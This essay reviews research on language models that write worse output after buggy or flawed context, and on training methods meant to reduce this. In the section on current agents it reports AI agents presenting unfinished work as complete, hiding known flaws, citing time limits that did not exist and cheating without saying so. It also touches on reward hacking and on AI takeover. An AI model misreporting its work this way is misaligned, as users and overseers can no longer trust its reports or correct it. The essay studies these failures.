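Step 2 is more open to dispute. Codex's performance after clean code doesn't show that it could do as well after buggy code. Someone who can add up a column of figures in a quiet room may be unable to do it while a colleague reads out other numbers, and we wouldn't accuse them of not trying. Every calculation in a language model depends on the whole context, so the model may have no separate skill, unaffected by that context, for the right instruction to bring out. Typos in a mathematics problem, for example, can garble the numbers, and nobody would call the resulting mistakes a refusal to help the user.

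Chen and colleagues considered this objection and thought it unlikely to explain much of their result. Robustness failures occur on input that is unusual for the model, but GitHub contains plenty of poor code, and they had chosen common bugs. They also found that Codex tended to reproduce GPT-3's biases when prompted to write comments about particular social groups. They tentatively explain that problem as a robustness failure, since this use of the model is unlike its further training on code.

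Their reply makes it unlikely that the bugs simply confused Codex, but it doesn't show that the ability to write good code was still available with the bugs in the prompt. Testing that requires leaving the flawed material in place, changing something else and measuring how much of the lost performance returns. Karvonen's chess experiment did this with a skill vector, which recovered half of the 16-layer model's lost win rate without undoing the random moves. Removing GPT-J's later layers recovered a little over a third of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels.

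Both figures are minimum estimates of what the models could still do, because a better technique might recover more, and failing to recover the rest doesn't prove that the ability was gone. For Codex, the only evidence of this kind is the comment, which helped a little. The case for misalignment would be stronger if a small amount of fine-tuning had taught Codex to write good code after one set of bugs and the improvement had carried over to different bugs.

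### Can a text predictor be misaligned?

Others object that Codex did nothing wrong. Its training rewarded likely continuations, and more bugs are a likely continuation of buggy code. AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Adam Shimi debated this online in 2021.

Shah had praised the experiment because it resembled what he expected from dangerous AI systems, which would know how to do what people want but wouldn't be motivated to do it. Shimi thought this credited the model with too much agency. He saw such models as simulators of whatever processes produce text. In his view, a simulator that continues buggy code with buggy code is working as intended, and skilled users write their prompts accordingly instead of expecting it to work out what they mean.

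Shah answered that he cared whether the model solved his problem, whatever it was trained to do. He compared the model to AI systems that exploit a badly designed reward, which researchers call misaligned even though they do what their training rewarded. He also did not think that "know" implied goals, since people say that Google Maps knows about traffic. By "not motivated" he meant only that the model had no motivation to help, not that it wanted something else. Shimi replied that even this wording suggests that motives are the right way to think about the model.

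Shimi wondered whether calling the behaviour misaligned bothered him because it was so predictable. Anyone who learns that Codex predicts the next token would expect it to follow buggy code with more bugs, whereas most examples of AI systems gaming their rewards are surprising. Shah didn't think predictability mattered, because a superintelligence devoted to making paperclips would still be misaligned even though it would obviously be bad.

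The person who wrote most of the paper's alignment appendix asked whether its language had the same fault. Shimi said it didn't, because the appendix put "trying" in quotation marks and explained "capable" in terms of what a prompt could get the model to do. He added that Shah had persuaded him that misalignment was the right term after all. But he considered this a fairly mild form, in which a model pursues a stand-in for what people want, and much less worrying than a model that deceives them.

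They had never disagreed much about what the model would do, and by the end they agreed about the word too. They left open whether larger models would remain simulators or become agents with their own goals. Shimi saw an advantage in a model without motives, because a user can redirect it by changing the prompt.

Shah's test, whether the model solves the user's problem, is very broad on its own. A reader of *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* asked why ordinary buggy software wouldn't also count as misaligned. The reader valued the concept because it named a new danger, machines that behave as if they were hostile. The Codex definition avoids part of this problem, since a spreadsheet with a wrong formula has no latent ability to apply the right one and so is broken but not misaligned. But the definition doesn't require anything like hostility, and readers who expect it will find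 "misaligned" too strong a word for a missing month.

The same article treats sycophancy as misalignment because AI systems are capable of producing text that disagrees with the user. This test of capability is too weak, since a model that contradicted people at random would also pass it. To meet the definition, a model must be able to disagree when the user is wrong and agree when the user is right.

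### What if the user wants several things?

A model might also have good reason to think the user wants consistency. Suppose a teacher is preparing a worksheet on debugging and has written three functions, each with a small mistake. The most helpful fourth function has a mistake too. The definition doesn't apply here, because the user prefers B.

This could explain Codex's behavior without misalignment when the prompt contained only buggy solutions, although the sample outputs in the task descriptions are evidence against that explanation. The explanation fails when a comment in the prompt also asked for correct code. The prompts with the comment are therefore the better test of misalignment, even though the drop in quality was slightly smaller there.

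A further difficulty is that most users want more than one thing. Later in 2021, Beth Barnes, who co-wrote the Codex paper, called for more measurements of alignment. She suggested, for example, comparing a model's answers to trivia questions when they follow common misconceptions and when they follow correct information. A commenter replied that the definition doesn't work well however one interprets A and B.

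If A and B are particular pieces of text, the model must be able to produce exactly A and to tell when the user wants exactly that text, which is seldom a useful requirement. If they are properties, such as "working" and "buggy", the user prefers A only when everything else is equal. The user may also want code that is short, clear, elegant or free of profanity, and a model that does badly on one property may still be doing as well as it can overall. To show misalignment, one would have to show that the model could do better overall and that it understood how the user would balance these aims. The commenter accepted that the Codex example would probably count as misalignment even under this stricter test.

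Barnes said she had been thinking of properties. She agreed that the definition contains a hidden "all else being equal", but didn't expect it to change many conclusions about the models of the time. Ideally, A would be the best answer according to the user and B every worse answer, but she preferred narrower categories because they are simpler to analyse. She also warned against judging by single examples, since even a model that guessed at random what the user wanted would sometimes be right, and a researcher could pick out those cases.

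Her reply is convincing for missing bounds checks, because adding one takes a line or so of code and sacrifices almost nothing else that a user might care about. It is less convincing for writing, where a patient might reasonably choose either a complete medical answer or a simpler one that leaves out information but is easier to read. A lower score for completeness is then weak evidence that the model could have served the user better.

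The commenter also questioned inferring a skill from a harder task that requires it. We can't be sure from the outside that a model adds three-digit numbers by adding single digits, because it may use a method that never handles the digits separately. Barnes agreed that the inference depends on assumptions about how the model works inside, and hoped that a closely related ability would be good enough for most purposes. In another reply, she said she had no precise criterion for when fine-tuning is light enough to reveal a skill without adding to it.

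### The definition applied to five kinds of context

The table applies the definition to the experiments on each kind of flawed context. The last column is a judgement, since few of these experiments were designed to test the definition.

| Context | Would the user prefer a better answer? | Could the model give it with the flaw still present? | Could it tell what the user wanted? | Best-supported reading |
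|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Yes, where tests or real attacks define success | Often: agents do better after a warning | Yes for current agents; assumed for Codex | Mostly alignment |
| Labelled examples | Yes for one wrong label among many; unclear for flipped labels | Partly: GPT-J improves without its later layers but stays well below its baseline | Unclear, as prompts rarely say whether the labels are right | Possibly alignment for scattered mistakes; perhaps no failure for flipped labels |
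| Earlier failed attempts | Yes | Yes for running totals, if the model reasons first; often uncertain for hard problems | Yes, where the prompt asks for a correct solution | Mixed, with robustness a serious possibility for hard problems |
| User mistakes | Yes for facts; less clear for opinions | Often: fewer models prove false theorems if told to check them first | Partly: "prove that" asks for a proof, not a verdict | Alignment, where the model can detect the mistake |
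| Writing style | Often unclear, as some users want simpler answers | Often not, if typos garble the question; yes for some medical answers | Partly: clear only when the user says how full the answer should be | Robustness for typos; alignment for some oversimplified answers |

Code fits the definition best, mainly because the user's preference is so clear. With flipped labels, people disagree about what the user wants, and measuring the model's ability cannot settle that. With earlier failed attempts, the user's preference is obvious but it is unclear whether the model could have done better, so researchers who want to show misalignment need evidence that it could.

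The entries "often" and "partly" also hide differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro could often tell when a theorem was false, so writing a proof anyway may be an alignment failure, whereas Step 3.5 Flash may do the same because it lacks mathematical ability.

### When a model recognises an error and follows it anyway

A model may recognise an error without being able to produce the right answer, and the definition of misalignment requires that ability. Suppose a model writes that the existing functions all leave out December, and then writes another one that does the same. This looks like misalignment, but the comment doesn't show that the model could have written a correct function.

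When a model recognizes a flaw in its context but still does worse, how strongly that suggests misalignment depends on the task. A programmer who notices a missing bounds check can usually fix it easily, but a Game of 24 player can see that a draft makes 10 without knowing how to make 24. Qwen3-32B scored below its clean-context baseline on this puzzle even when it had judged the draft to be wrong, possibly because the draft made a solution harder to find. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs of false theorems are better evidence of misalignment, because a model that can tell a theorem is false can give a better answer just by saying so.

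It also matters when the model recognizes the flaw. The coding agents in Sun and colleagues' experiment usually found the security hole when the researchers asked them to check their finished work. That request directs attention to the problem, and finding a mistake on a page is often easier than avoiding it while writing. People who proofread their own letters find typos they know how to correct, but that doesn't mean they made them deliberately. In the discussion of her post, Barnes raised the related possibility that a model might have knowledge in one part of its network that isn't connected to the part that produces its answers, much as people rely on knowledge they can't put into words.

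The letter-writer meets every condition of the Codex definition, because the reader would prefer no typos and the writer knows this and can spell. Since the definition leaves out intention, it doesn't distinguish a slip from disregard for what the user wants. Comparing contexts helps tell them apart, because a careless slip should be about as likely in a clean repository as in a flawed one. If the error appears mainly where the surrounding code already has it, the context is influencing the model, and ordinary carelessness doesn't fully explain the error.

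### The same dispute about current agents

The argument resumed in April 2026, when Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He wrote mostly about how Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, since replaced by newer models, handled long, difficult tasks that he gave them with little supervision. The agents often stopped early, presented incomplete work as finished and played down its problems.

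Several of Greenblatt's examples resemble the hard case. When he asked an agent whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. Another time, agents built a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but the questions gave away the result of one step. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked if there were any issues, it immediately pointed out the flaw.

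His attempts to correct the behaviour are a rough test of latent ability. He gave the agents a checklist, then required a second agent to review the work, and finally blocked them from finishing until they had declared the task thoroughly complete. Some still made excuses, such as time limits that didn't exist. He estimates that measures tailored to the problem resolved about 80% of one aspect and about 50% of another. This suggests the agents could do considerably better than they did by default. However, he also split up tasks and ran extra agents, which may have added ability as well as revealing it.

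A user who replied to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described a simpler case. Claude would identify the right way to fix a design problem, say it was too big a change, and apply a patch instead. When the user made it undo the patch, it carried out the proper fix, usually in less time than the patch had taken. This is one person's account, but only the user's demand changed between the patch and the proper fix.

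Redwood Research mainly blames training that rewarded the appearance of success on hard-to-check tasks, which is a different cause from quality-matching. But Greenblatt also thinks the models match the mood of what they read, so they behave worse after noticing problems in earlier outputs. He didn't run a controlled comparison, which could give the agent the same task but replace the earlier outputs with careful, candid ones. If its work improved, it had been matching its context, because a habit from training should persist despite the change.

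He doesn't claim every example is misalignment. When an agent quietly loosens the requirements of a hard task, he suspects it has partly misunderstood them and partly failed to check whether its version is acceptable. He is unsure how to classify an agent that overlooks a flaw in someone else's work. He considers cheating without mentioning it more clearly misaligned.

In one reply, an AI lab employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" accepted most of the observations and admitted to having underestimated their importance, but put "misaligned" in quotation marks. Many older ideas of misalignment were about models that plot against their developers or pursue harmful goals across many situations, and wouldn't include a model that makes only a superficial effort at tasks that are hard to evaluate. The employee saw no sign of plotting or such goals in current models. Instead,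 the employee thought the agents were following bad habits learned in training, which would be easier to detect than a strategy and would mostly make the agents less useful.

The two sides therefore agree on much of the evidence but differ over which failures to call misalignment. Under the Codex definition, bad habits count as misalignment. The employee's view is closer to that of the reader who wanted to reserve the word for machines that act as if they were hostile, though the employee still considered the habits a serious problem.

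Another commenter wrote that Greenblatt's concerns involve both alignment and capability, and doubted that the distinction was the most helpful one. Wei Dai, in another reply, thought it important to keep the two apart. Users can easily see when a model isn't trying, because it happens even on simple tasks. Mistakes a model makes while trying to solve very hard problems may be more dangerous, because the work can look right both to people and to the model.

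A third commenter asked why the same sloppiness wouldn't also ruin a complicated attempt by AI systems to take over. Greenblatt answered that it depends on whether the sloppiness comes from incompetence or misalignment, and that today's is "somewhere in between". Sun and colleagues' results give a rough idea of what "in between" could mean for newer agents. The cases where agents found the security hole when reviewing their own code fit the definition fairly well, since the agents could identify the flaw and the repair was usually small. In the other cases, roughly a quarter to a third, the agents may not have been able to see that anything was wrong.

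## Which pretraining choices reduce quality-matching?

If quality-matching comes from predicting text of mixed quality, as the author-inference account holds, developers may be able to weaken it by changing that text. In 2021, Chen and colleagues suggested that developers either remove buggy and insecure code before training, or label all the code by quality and supply the "high quality" label when people use the model. Other researchers have since tried training models on mistakes followed by corrections.

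| Approach | How it should weaken quality-matching | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The model expects few careless authors | It gets no practice at continuing poor text well |
| Labelling | A label tells the model what quality comes next | The label may be inaccurate, or the context may outweigh it |
| Recovery examples | The model learns that good text can follow a mistake | It may also learn to make the mistakes |

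Any of these choices could raise a model's average score without reducing quality-matching. Suppose a model writes buggy functions 10% of the time after clean code and 30% of the time after buggy code, and a new training method lowers these rates to 5% and 25%. The model writes better code, but buggy context still raises its bug rate by 20 percentage points. Few studies of pretraining have measured this gap.

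### Does removing poor text help?

In the worked example, a filter that removed about 98% of the careless programmers' files would cut their share from 30% to 1%. The predicted bug rate would then be 8% after one buggy function but 34% after three, as with a strong Assistant default. An imperfect filter therefore mainly protects against small amounts of flawed context.

With a perfect filter, the formula predicts a bug rate of 5% whatever the context, but it assumes the model has learned its training data perfectly. Careful programmers write three buggy functions in a row only once in 8,000 times (0.05³), so the filtered data would contain almost no examples of what follows. A real model might then do badly because the context is unfamiliar, which would be a robustness failure rather than quality-matching.

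Filtering training data can improve a model's average quality. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) describes code models with up to 1.3 billion weights, trained on heavily filtered code and synthetic textbook-style material. The smallest earlier model to score close to 30% on HumanEval had 2.7 billion weights and was trained on 100 times as much text. But HumanEval's prompts are clean, so these scores don't measure how the models continue buggy code.

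In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested the effect of flawed context directly, using artificial languages. Each language has rules that build a string by repeatedly replacing one symbol with two or three others, much as a sentence divides into phrases and phrases into words. The strings are a few hundred symbols long, and a program can check whether they follow the rules. They trained small models on these strings, then took the first 50 symbols of new strings, replaced about 15% of them at random, and had the models continue from there. A completion counted as correct if it followed the rules when joined to the original 50 symbols.

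Models trained only on correct strings succeeded about 30% of the time. Including damaged strings in the training data taught the models to cope with bad text and raised the rate to between 60% and 82%, depending on the kind of damage. It made little difference whether 10% or all of the training strings were damaged.

However, these rates depend on a low sampling temperature, which makes the program favour likely tokens more strongly. At temperature 1, the program follows the model's probabilities exactly. If the right symbol has a probability of 85% and a wrong one 15%, a temperature of 0.2 cuts the chance of the wrong one to about 0.02%. At temperature 1, the models trained on damaged strings developed what Allen-Zhu and Li call a "mode switch". They mostly completed correct openings correctly, but always made further mistakes after damaged ones.

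The models trained on damaged strings showed quality-matching, since lowering the temperature showed that they could do much better with the damage still in place. The models trained on clean strings mostly failed even at a low temperature, which looks more like a robustness failure.

Lowering the temperature helps only when the right choice is more likely than the mistake. If every similar function in a project omits a bounds check, the most likely continuation may omit it too, and a low temperature would make that error even more likely. Chen and colleagues ran their Codex experiment at a temperature of 0.2 and still found that buggy examples led to worse code.

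### Filtered and unfiltered web text

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from ordinary text in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. They continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on either a filtered collection of web text or documents selected for unsafe content from a less filtered version of that collection. A larger model then judged whether each new model continued a passage better than the original did. A score of 50% means the two were equally good.

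| Further training | Win rate after ordinary text | Win rate after unsafe text | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 76.9 |
| Filtered text | 49.0% | 44.9% | 77.0 |
| Text selected for unsafe content | 54.5% | 52.6% | 75.5 |

The results fit both predicted effects of filtering. The model trained on filtered text was only slightly safer than the one trained on unsafe text, and it wrote worse continuations of unsafe passages. However, the two training sets also differed in size and source. The unsafe test passages came from the same collection as the unsafe training text, which may have helped the model trained on that text. An unsafe passage can also be well written, so the result may not apply to buggy code.

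Bad text in the training data may also make later corrections easier. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models with about a billion weights on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the base models more toxic, but it also made toxicity easier to separate from other features in their activations. The researchers could then reduce toxicity with less damage to the models' general abilities. Nobody seems to have tested this for code, but if carelessness works the same way, a model may need to see some careless code before developers can steer it away from carelessness, as the skill vector did for the chess models.

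### How conditional training works

Labelling keeps the poor text but tells the model which text is poor. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a method called conditional training on models with 124 million weights. In one task, they wanted the model to follow PEP 8, the style guide for Python code. The method has four steps:

1. A program checks every line of the training code and counts its style violations.
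2. The researchers put a "good" tag before each line without violations and a "bad" tag before each of the others. They leave a random 1% untagged so that the model can also handle ordinary text.
3. The model trains as usual, by predicting the next token.
4. At use, the prompt begins with the "good" tag, and the program sets the probability of the "bad" tag to zero.

The model can still learn things like how a function works from a badly formatted line, while associating the bad formatting with the "bad" tag.

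Conditional training reduced style violations, but filtering reduced them further. (The paper gives these scores only in graphs.) On HumanEval, with 100 attempts per problem, the filtered model also matched one with ordinary training, while the tagged model did worse. Korbak and colleagues also measured general ability by how closely a model's predictions matched those of a much larger Codex model, and there the filtered model did worse than the tagged one. Their results for code therefore don't clearly favour either method.

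Tags worked best for toxicity. A classifier gave text from the ordinary model an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for text from the model trained with tags. Introducing tags early also helped. In a task where models had to avoid revealing personal information, the violation rate was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 with tags in only the second half, and 0.0023 with tags in only the last tenth.

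These scores come from text that the models wrote without a prompt, so they measure average quality. Korbak and colleagues also used another model to write prompts to provoke bad output and improve them over ten rounds. On toxicity and personal information, models with conditional training still did up to ten times better than ordinary ones. Many of the most effective toxicity prompts were insults, which makes this a fairly direct test of flawed context. But all the models produced worse output as the prompts improved. For code style, the researchers scored the prompt together with the response, so a badly formatted prompt worsened the score whatever the model wrote.

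### When can a tag outweigh the context?

Suppose a file contains three buggy functions, so the predicted chance of a bug in the next one is 40%, or odds of 0.67. A "good" tag before the next function multiplies these odds by P(good tag | bug) / P(good tag | no bug), provided the checker's result for a function doesn't depend on the rest of the file. The two lines below compare a reliable checker, which tags 2% of buggy functions and 90% of clean ones as good, with one that is based mainly on style and tags 80% of buggy functions as good.

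Reliable tag: 0.67 × (0.02 / 0.90) ≈ 0.015, a bug rate of 1.5%

Style tag: 0.67 × (0.80 / 0.90) ≈ 0.59, a bug rate of 37%

The reliable tag almost cancels the effect of the context because it describes the next function directly, while the earlier bugs are only indirect evidence about it. The style tag carries little information about bugs, so the context still has the larger effect.

A tag for the whole file is weaker than a tag on every line or function, even when it is accurate. If 90% of careful programmers' files get the "good" tag and 2% of careless programmers' files do, the tag divides the odds of a careless author by 45. But each buggy function multiplies those odds by 8, so three multiply them by 512. Even with the tag, the predicted bug rate is about 7% after one buggy function and 34% after three. Few files with three bugs would get a "good" tag, so a real model would also have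 few training examples of this combination. When every line or function has its own tag, the training data often shows good work following bad. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging individual sentences or lines worked substantially better than the usual practice of tagging whole documents.

### Tags for correct programs

DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, learned from solutions tagged as correct or incorrect and always received the "correct" tag when writing new ones. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that this improved performance, but the model didn't depend heavily on the tag. The drop in scores without it wasn't statistically significant. With the "incorrect" tag, AlphaCode was just as likely to produce at least one correct program among many attempts. It did worse only when it had to choose ten programs to submit, perhaps because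 more of its wrong programs passed the example tests.

Ordinary code already contains informal labels, such as comments and file names. In *StarCoder* (2023), researchers put a file name and a comment before each HumanEval problem, indicating that the correct implementation would follow. StarCoder's pass rate rose from 33.6% to 40.8%. The same prefix hardly affected a related model, StarCoderBase, and made CodeGen worse. The researchers added the prefix to stop models from leaving functions empty, so some of the gain may have come from more finished programs rather than more careful ones.

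Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Introspective X Training*. They had a language model rate documents on writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, put one of five quality labels before each rated document, and trained a model with 7.5 billion weights from scratch. It averaged 48.7 on a set of benchmarks and scored 37.7% on HumanEval, compared with 43.1 and 32.8% for ordinary training. In related runs that continued from a partly trained model, the benefit almost disappeared when the researchers used the model without the label, so the label itself must have been prompting the models to produce better work.

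None of these three studies measured what models write after flawed code. The labels in Cui and colleagues' study also apply to whole documents, so by the calculation above, they may do little to reduce quality-matching once a file contains several bugs.

### Does it help to say where the text came from?

Web addresses are an easy substitute for quality labels, since developers usually have the address of every page they collect. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put the address before each document for most of training, then removed it near the end so that the models would also work without it. This method made pretraining up to 33% faster. Adding a suitable address to the prompt improved performance further and reduced harmful output.

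Such labels may also affect how much a model infers from its context. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this with artificial languages. Models trained with metadata were worse than ordinary models at inferring hidden properties of the text from short prompts, but about as good with long ones. The paper presents the weaker inference as a drawback, because models often need to infer what kind of text they are reading. But it could reduce quality-matching, since a model that infers less from one buggy function may be less likely to write another. This benefit would probably disappear in a long file. The study didn't measure quality, so any effect on quality-matching remains a guess.

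### Training on mistakes and their corrections

Most published text either leaves mistakes uncorrected or shows only the corrected version, so readers rarely see someone make an error, notice it and fix it on the next line. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) added examples of this kind of correction to pretraining data in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, the series that includes Allen-Zhu and Li's paper.

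The researchers used computer-generated school mathematics problems in which some quantities depend on others. A common mistake is to start calculating a quantity before knowing the numbers it depends on. They inserted such mistakes into correct solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step. They kept the amount of training text the same, so models trained on corrections saw fewer problems.

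The training problems needed at most 15 operations. On problems that needed 23, accuracy was 78% after training on error-free solutions and 94% after training on solutions with a mistake before about half of the steps. The models didn't learn to make many mistakes of their own. Even after training with mistakes before 20% of the steps, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, because the correct step was still the most likely one at any point.

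Recognising a mistake was not enough to fix it. Ye and colleagues took a model trained on error-free solutions and added a detector that identified bad steps from the model's activations with about 99% accuracy. The model retried each step the detector flagged. In another version of the test, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%, while pretraining on corrections raised it to 95%. Recognising the mistake may also not be enough to fix some of the wrong drafts in the Game of 24.

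Every test began with a clean problem, so the only mistakes in the context were the model's own. The results show that models can learn to recover from these, but not that they will write good code in a buggy file, which has no "go back" marker. Real text also contains many kinds of mistake, and writing corrections for them takes a lot of work. An easier method, copying a later step of the solution to an earlier point and treating it as the mistake, worked almost as well here. Attempts to teach the skill after pretraining have been less successful. For example, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant improvement from supervised training on artificial errors.

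No one seems to have published a test of this method on ordinary text at the scale of a commercial model. But models do learn some ability to recover from errors during ordinary pretraining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, planted errors in chains of reasoning and tested whether models could still reach the right answer. This ability appeared early in pretraining and improved steadily. The study compared amounts of training rather than kinds of text, so it doesn't show whether adding corrections would help.

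*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected errors from outside more often. It linked this to corrections being rare in many post-training datasets. Adding "Wait" after an error made models more likely to correct it, so they already had some ability to correct themselves.

### Good endings for bad beginnings

Tan and colleagues trained a model to write good continuations of bad contexts, the situation that matters most for quality-matching. They split documents into a beginning and the next 128 tokens. The model wrote 16 continuations of each beginning, and a judge model compared them with each other and with the original text. Training then made the best continuation more likely and the worst less likely. Unlike filtering, this method keeps bad beginnings in the training data, but without teaching the model to continue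 them badly.

After unsafe passages, the new model beat the original 77.7% of the time, compared with 52.6% for a model trained ordinarily on the same collection. The new model's average safety score was 91.1, up from 76.9 for the original.

Training on better endings alone improved quality much less. Tan and colleagues had a model rewrite the unsafe endings, then used ordinary next-token training on the results. The win rate after unsafe passages was 50.6%, about the same as with no further training. In models trained from scratch, rewritten endings raised the safety score from 85.2 to 96.7 but didn't improve quality after unsafe text. The rewriting model's main task was to make text safe, so rewrites aimed at quality might work better.

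Much of the improvement also didn't depend on bad context. Compared with ordinary training, the full method raised the win rate by 19 points after ordinary passages and 25 points after unsafe ones. The extra 6 points suggest that the model got better specifically at recovering from a bad beginning. But each win rate compares the model with the original on the same kind of passage, so we can't tell from these figures how much worse the model still writes after an unsafe passage than after an ordinary one.

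## Which fine-tuning and reinforcement learning choices reduce quality-matching?

Developers can also reduce quality-matching after pretraining, which costs far less than training a new base model. Post-training looks well suited to this because it grades what the model writes. A function that leaves out December fails a unit test even if the functions above it have the same bug, so a model rewarded only for passing tests should gain nothing by copying the bug. But the model can learn not to copy bugs only if its training prompts contain them.

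### Why ordinary rewards may miss the problem

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. A common version called GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and gives attempt i the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these rewards for that problem. Attempts with a positive score become more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt is right, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing.

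Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* that this happens more often as models improve. The learning signal from a problem grows with √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate. The square root is 0.22 when the model succeeds 95% of the time and peaks at 0.5 when it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model solves 95% of its tasks in a clean context but only 50% after a wrong suggestion. It would then learn more than twice as much from a prompt with a wrong suggestion, but it will seldom see one if nearly all its training prompts are clean.

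Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to choose answers that agree with the user, so rewards based on human preferences may encourage a model to accept a user's mistake.

### Planting wrong answers during training

Nam and colleagues tried to make three small models resist wrong answers by rewarding only the right answer. As in their other experiments, they planted wrong answers from the user or the assistant. They trained each model on ARC, a set of school science questions, or on ToMBench, which asks what people in a story know or think. They then tested the model on new questions of the same kind and on two other datasets.

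RLVR with planted errors reportedly raised accuracy by 43% relative to ordinary RLVR when the assistant had made the mistakes, and by 60% when the user had. The published scores rise on average from 40.9% to 56.4% after the assistant's mistakes, a relative gain of 38% rather than 43%, and from 32.6% to 52.2% after the user's. Ordinary RLVR had made little difference, since the untrained models averaged 37.5% after the assistant's mistakes and 33.1% after the user's.

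The averages hide large differences. In the table, every score except those in the second column comes from questions with a planted error.

| Model, test and source of the error | Untrained, no error | Untrained | Ordinary RLVR | RLVR with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, ARC, user | 91.4% | 71.6% | 14.4% | 91.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MotiveBench, assistant | 38.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SocialIQA, user | 70.0% | 35.1% | 34.8% | 41.9% |
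| Qwen3 4B, GPQA, assistant | 40.9% | 17.2% | 16.2% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU-Pro, user | 65.7% | 57.4% | 60.3% | 56.5% |

In the first row, ordinary RLVR made Qwen2.5 3B far more vulnerable to a user's mistake, while RLVR with errors brought it back to its clean-context baseline. The drop to 14.4% isn't typical. On the same test, ordinary RLVR raised Gemma 2 2B from 57.0% to 67.5%.

Qwen3 4B, the strongest of the three, gained on the social tests but not on the science and general-knowledge ones. On GPQA it still lost more than half its accuracy after three wrong replies from the assistant, even though it had been trained to ignore wrong answers to easier science questions. The user's mistakes did less harm on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, but there the model scored almost 4 points lower with the new training than with ordinary RLVR.

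Part of the improvement may come from models learning never to choose the planted answers, which would earn more reward because those answers were always wrong. Gemma's results on GPQA fit this explanation. After training with errors, it scored 14.1% when the prompt contained no planted answer and 33.8% when the assistant had already given a wrong one three times. A model that rules out the planted answer and guesses among the other three options will be right a third of the time. The earlier replies may also have helped Gemma format its answers, since its score without them is well below the 25% expected from guessing. Testing the trained models with correct suggestions would help settle this, but Nam and colleagues report no such test.

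Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Adding planted errors to it improved accuracy by 34% to 35% over ordinary DPO.

Neither method reliably made models better at correcting themselves. When the models made three attempts at each GPQA question, with their own earlier answers in the context, Qwen2.5 3B scored 40.9% after ordinary RLVR and 41.9% after RLVR with errors, and Qwen3 4B scored 53.0% and 54.0%. Only Gemma improved much, from 26.8% to 34.9%. Nam and colleagues explain that their training preserves the ability a model already has. A planted mistake often makes a model fail a question it could otherwise answer, whereas a model is more likely to make its own mistakes on questions it can't answer at all.

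### Starting in the middle of a wrong solution

A reasoning model can also make a mistake partway through its own working. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to recover from such mistakes. They had it attempt 7,500 mathematics problems 128 times each and selected 2,147 that it solved 121 to 127 times. For each of these, they took a failed attempt and cut it off at the point from which the model would reach the right answer about half the time. They then trained the model to finish the problem from there, rewarding only a correct final answer.

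Training with wrong openings raised the model's average score on five mathematics tests from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary RLVR on the same problems, without the wrong openings, reached 40.7%. These tests gave the model just the problem, so they measure general skill. Kim and colleagues also tested the model with partial solutions. Wrong ones reduced its accuracy less than they did for models with ordinary training, but correct ones also helped it less because it was more inclined to abandon them.

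*DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to recover from wrong openings written by a weaker model, and lengthened the openings as the trained model got better at recovering. The average score on five reasoning tests rose from 39.6% with GRPO alone to 42.2% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 43.0% to 44.9% for one with 8 billion. Training from the weaker model's correct openings did worse than GRPO alone, at 36.6% and 39.6%, so practice at continuing another model's text can't explain the gains.

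They also tracked the difference in accuracy between attempts that started from scratch and attempts that started from a wrong opening, which is close to a direct measure of quality-matching. When the openings came from the model's own failed attempts before training, the difference averaged 14.9 percentage points over the run but 2.2 points in the last 200 of its 1,200 steps. For the weaker model's openings, it averaged 6.9 points and ended at 3.9. These were problems the model was training on, so the difference may be larger on new ones. It is also unclear whether practice with wrong mathematics would help a model write better code in a buggy repository.

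### Teaching a model to start again

Cheng and colleagues showed GPT-OSS-20B complete examples of what to do with a draft. They fine-tuned it on 80,000 of them, half with a correct draft and half with a wrong one. Each example for a wrong draft had three parts:

1. The model checks the draft and correctly judges it to be wrong.
2. A fixed sentence says that the problem needs a new solution.
3. A correct solution follows, which the model had written earlier without seeing any draft.

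In the other examples, the model judges the draft correct and reuses its answer. The aim was therefore to make the model selective about which drafts it reuses.

| Test | No draft, before | Wrong draft, before | Wrong draft, after | Correct draft, before | Correct draft, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 40.6% | 73.1% | 50.6% |
| AIME25 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% | 73.6% | 49.0% |
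| HMMT24 | 40.2% | 13.3% | 19.2% | 70.3% | 44.9% |
| HMMT25 | 58.6% | 21.2% | 27.8% | 76.8% | 49.1% |

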